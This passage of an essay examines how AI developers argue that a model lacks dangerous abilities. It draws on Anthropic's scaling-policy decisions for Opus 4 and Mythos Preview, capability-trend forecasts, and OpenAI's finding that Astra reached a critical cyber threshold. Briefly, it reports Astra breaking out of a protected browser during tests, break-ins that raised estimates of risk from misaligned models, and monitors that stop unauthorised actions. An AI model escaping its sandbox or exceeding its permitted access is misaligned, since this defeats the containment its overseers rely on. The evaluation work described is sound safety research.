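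The post's central claim is too strong, as a commenter pointed out, because careful experiments on current models can reveal something about later ones. The post also predicted that language models would remain safe at any size, because the limit that made them safe would also keep them from making great scientific discoveries. Their results in mathematics since then have cast doubt on that limit, and therefore on the prediction. But the danger in the scenario is real, and a developer can reduce it by recording the limitation that each safety conclusion depends on.

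### "Could not rule out": Claude Opus 4

In 2025, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, its voluntary framework for catastrophic risks, put the burden of proof on those who wanted to release a model with only basic protections. Anthropic had to strengthen its protections if a model reached a dangerous level of ability or if the company had not yet determined that the model was "sufficiently far below" that level.

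A model would reach one such threshold if it could significantly help people with a basic scientific education obtain, make or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic had judged an earlier model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, to be far enough below this threshold, although it showed some improvement on the proxy tasks. In May 2025 the company could not make the same judgment about Claude Opus 4. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) explains that the new model did clearly better on some of the proxy tasks, and that some outside testers reported that it performed qualitatively differently from any model they had tested before.

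Anthropic released Opus 4 with stronger protections as a precaution, although it had not established that the model was dangerous. It said it might remove the protections if further tests showed they were unnecessary. They included programs that check questions and answers and block a narrow range of information about weapons, and stricter security for the model's weights. Anthropic concluded that the smaller Claude Sonnet 4, which showed more modest improvements, did not approach the threshold.

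At the same time, Anthropic ruled out that Opus 4 needed ASL-4, the next level of protections. *Anthropic is quietly backpedalling on its safety commitments*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, objects that the company had promised in 2023 to define ASL-4 before releasing a model of this kind, and had not publicly done so. A spokesperson replied that the 2023 policy was outdated and that a 2024 revision had changed how the levels worked. An inability argument depends on whether the company had defined the ability that would require ASL-4, because nobody can test for an undefined ability.

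### What developers ruled out in 2026

When Anthropic (2026) revised the policy in February 2026, it admitted that its thresholds had proved much more ambiguous than expected. Its models now passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low. But passing was not strong evidence that the risk was high either. Anthropic had supported a long laboratory trial to learn more, but the trial's results were also ambiguous, and more powerful models are available by the time such studies finish.

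Anthropic's revised Responsible Scaling Policy puts less emphasis on ruling abilities in or out and more on assessing risk overall. It requires a Risk Report every three to six months. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the company had committed under the original policy to pause development if it could not put adequate protections in place before reaching the next level.

Anthropic applied the new approach to Mythos Preview, whose system card distinguishes two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. CB-1 is the ability to significantly help people with basic technical training make known weapons. CB-2 is the ability to significantly help more expert groups make new weapons that could do far more damage than past catastrophes such as COVID-19. For each test, Anthropic specified a result that it would consider notable.

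| Test | Notable result | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|
| Two long virology tasks | Above 0.80 | 0.81 and 0.94 |
| Virology questions with images | At least 0.221, the experts' average | 0.574 |
| Biologists use the model to write a laboratory protocol | On average, fewer than 1.8 critical errors out of a possible 18 | 4.3 |
| Experts rate the model's help from 0 to 4 (for CB-1) | A median of at least 2 | 2 |
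| The same ratings (for CB-2) | A third of the experts, and at least three, give a 4 | None did |
| Modelling and designing biological sequences | Two levels: better than three-quarters of the human participants, and better than the best of them | Reached the first level but not the second |

Anthropic found it hard to be confident about CB-1 and applied its stronger protections. It concluded that the model was below CB-2, mainly because of its poor scientific judgement. Experts found that the model tended to choose complicated plans over simple, practical ones and rarely challenged a user's mistaken assumptions.

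This evidence supports the claim that the model could not replace an expert. It is weaker evidence about a team that already has experts, who could supply the judgement themselves and use the model to save time. Anthropic acknowledged that it was uncertain how much the model might speed up such a team. The relevance condition is therefore in doubt for the people most able to make a new weapon.

The tests for automated AI research could no longer rule out that capability, because Mythos Preview exceeded the thresholds for top human performance on all of them. Anthropic therefore relied mostly on its staff's experience of working with the model. The company still judged the model to be below the capability threshold for automated AI research, but with less confidence than for any earlier model.

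Later decisions often depended on comparisons with other models. In May 2026, Anthropic (2026) judged the risk from Claude Opus 4.8 to be low partly because it was no more capable than Mythos Preview. Anthropic assessed Claude Sonnet 5.5 by comparing it with the stronger Opus 5.5, which the company had found to be below its higher thresholds for weapons and autonomy. These comparisons are reasonable, but they carry over any mistake in the assessment of the model used for comparison.

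Anthropic also became less confident that its models were below the CB-2 threshold. In June, it placed Mythos 5 below the threshold but called this "a much less clear judgment" than for earlier models. It thought that without safeguards, the model could significantly help well-resourced attackers. In September, after the break-ins during cybersecurity tests, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophe from misaligned models from "very low" to "low".

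### Mythos Preview as a test of smooth extension

A developer that cannot test every future model in advance may try to predict their abilities from past progress, which Clymer and colleagues suggest as one way to show that an inability will last. Mythos Preview is a useful check on such forecasts. Anthropic considered the model's ability to attack computer systems so dangerous that it gave the model only to selected partners for defensive use, even though its Responsible Scaling Policy did not require this restriction.

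Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combines about fifteen cybersecurity tests into a single index. Scores had risen in a straight line since early 2025, and the version of Mythos Preview released in April was about seven months ahead of that trend, with a 90 per cent confidence interval of 3 to 13 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead.

A jump of seven months on an index can make a much larger difference in practice. Indexes of this kind place models and problems on a common scale. In the simplest version:

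chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(difficulty − ability))

A model five points below a problem's difficulty solves it 0.7 per cent of the time, or about twice in 300 attempts. Ability can rise steadily for a long time with little visible effect, but a rise from two points below the difficulty to two points above it then increases the success rate from 12 to 88 per cent. On one of the UK AI Security Institute's simulated networks, Mythos Preview completed the attack in three of ten attempts, while every other model had failed all ten.

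The case also shows how easily testers can miss a jump in capability. Some used an early version of Mythos Preview, which was close to GPT-5.5 in ability, and others used tests on which both models were already near the maximum score. The AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* found the clearest improvement on multi-step attacks.

Epoch AI's result applies mainly to writing exploits, and the evidence about finding flaws is less clear. After Mythos Preview's release, 21 notable organisations reported 142 per cent more serious flaws in April than in 2025, and 262 per cent more in May. But Anthropic had offered up to $100 million in credits for using the model, so some of the rise probably came from people searching harder. Mythos Preview found only one minor flaw in curl, a heavily checked program, and raised four false alarms. The company AISLE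 claimed that even small models with published weights could recognise several of the flaws Anthropic had showcased.

Progress on Anthropic's own index of general ability, which covers more than cybersecurity, also sped up. Recent progress was between 1.86 and 4.3 times as fast as before, depending on where the company divided the two periods. The model's score on the index is uncertain because few existing tests are hard enough to measure such a capable model precisely.

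In *Claude Mythos #3*, Mowshowitz doubts that the model broke the trend, given its larger size and the time since earlier models. But he considers the renewed ability to make models larger a break in itself. His reading would not help a developer who had relied on the trend, because it would mean that the trend depended on model size, which a company could change.

### How OpenAI settled the question for Astra

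Astra shows how a developer can resolve a "cannot rule out" case. OpenAI's safety framework includes a *Critical* threshold for cybersecurity. A model reaches it if it can find unknown flaws in many well-protected real systems and write working exploits for them without human help, or if it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on protected targets given only a general goal.

OpenAI announced on 7 August in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out this level of ability in Astra, which it had not yet released. It paused internal work with Astra that did not meet stricter security rules, and began monitoring the model during training and testing as well as in use.

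Astra then got a perfect score on a public test of writing exploits. OpenAI worried that the test material was in Astra's training data, so it built another test from 20 more recent flaws. During this test, Astra found and used two previously unknown flaws. In separate expert-led assessments, it broke out of a well-protected browser and took control of the computer running the browser. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) concluded that the model met the Critical threshold.

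OpenAI could end the uncertainty after only 25 days because a single working attack is good evidence that a model has an ability. Ruling out an ability takes more than one failed attempt. The company could no longer use an inability argument, so it justified Astra's September release with safeguards instead. These include training the model to refuse harmful requests, restricting access to its most advanced cybersecurity abilities, and using monitors that can stop unauthorised actions.

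### Can tests establish that a model is safe?

One criticism of inability arguments is that no set of tests can establish safety. Testers cannot try every prompt, tool or plan, and the model may improve after they finish. Developers accept much of this. OpenAI noted in its system card for Astra that an absence of observed failures in its behavioural tests "does not establish reliability across settings".

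A margin of safety addresses part of the criticism. Testers can find out how far a model is from being able to carry out a cyberattack by also giving it easier versions of the task and single steps from it. Fermi did something similar when he measured *k* in a pile too small to sustain a reaction. The margin must be large enough to cover any capabilities the testers failed to elicit and any that others may add while the model is in use.

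Repeat testing makes the necessary margin smaller. Suppose the trend suggests that the best models will reach a dangerous level in 12 months. If a new model then jumps ahead of the trend:

remaining margin = 12 months − time since the last test − size of the jump

With a test every six months and a seven-month jump, as with Mythos Preview, the margin could fall to −1 month, so a dangerous model could arrive before anyone tested for it. With a test every three months, at least two months would remain. A 13-month jump, the top of Epoch AI's range, would use up the whole margin even with no time between tests. A developer should therefore test each new model before using it widely, even if the forecast is reassuring.

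An expiry date prevents people from relying on an old result after the conditions have changed. Clymer and colleagues recommend that auditors watch for new evidence throughout the deployment window and withdraw approval if it undermines the safety case. Anthropic's Risk Reports partly serve this purpose, and its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force since July, provides for outside reviews of them. None of this works for published weights, since nobody can withdraw them when the approval expires.

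Even a large margin does not help if the testers overlooked a way to cause the harm. As with the safety reports on colliders, the chance that the argument is flawed can matter more than the calculated risk. Clymer and colleagues propose that independent experts write a "risk case", arguing that the system is dangerous, for regulators to read alongside the developer's safety case. This gives the experts a reason to look for harmful plans that the testers missed, but they may not find them all. The criticism is therefore right that tests cannot provide certainty, though they can support a claim that the risk from one model is low for a limited time.

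### Is "cannot rule out" an impossible standard?

The opposite criticism is that "cannot rule out" sets a standard no evidence could meet. Nobody can rule out every hidden ability in a model, so a developer who applied the standard literally could never release a model without extra protections.

Models have met the standard in practice. Anthropic cleared Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Sonnet 4, and OpenAI placed Astra's predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, below its Critical threshold. These models could meet the standard even if danger remained conceivable, because they only had to be far enough below the threshold. A developer can make this more precise by stating in advance the required margin and the results that would show it. Evidence can also meet Clymer and colleagues' limit of 0.1 per cent, although nobody yet knows how to calculate such a probability reliably.

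The criticism is stronger for models near a threshold. Repeat testing resolved the doubt about Astra in less than a month, but doubt about biological weapons lasted much longer. In May 2025, Anthropic could not rule out the need for stronger protections, and 11 months later it was still finding it hard to say whether a much more capable model had reached CB-1. Further tests had not settled the question, because the quick tests had become too easy and the slow ones took too long.

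Precautions can have expiry dates, just as releases can. Anthropic's statement that it might remove the protections on Opus 4 was a step toward this, but it didn't include a date or the result that would be enough to remove them. If it had included both, the company would have had to justify keeping the protections, and critics could have checked whether any realistic evidence would meet the standard for removal.

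How much doubt should trigger a precaution also depends on how burdensome the precaution is. Anthropic's filters sometimes block legitimate questions and use extra computing power, but the company could still release Opus 4 widely, so it was reasonable to apply them without proof of danger. A long pause in development would be far more burdensome, so a developer would need better evidence to justify one than a model beginning to pass a few proxy tasks.
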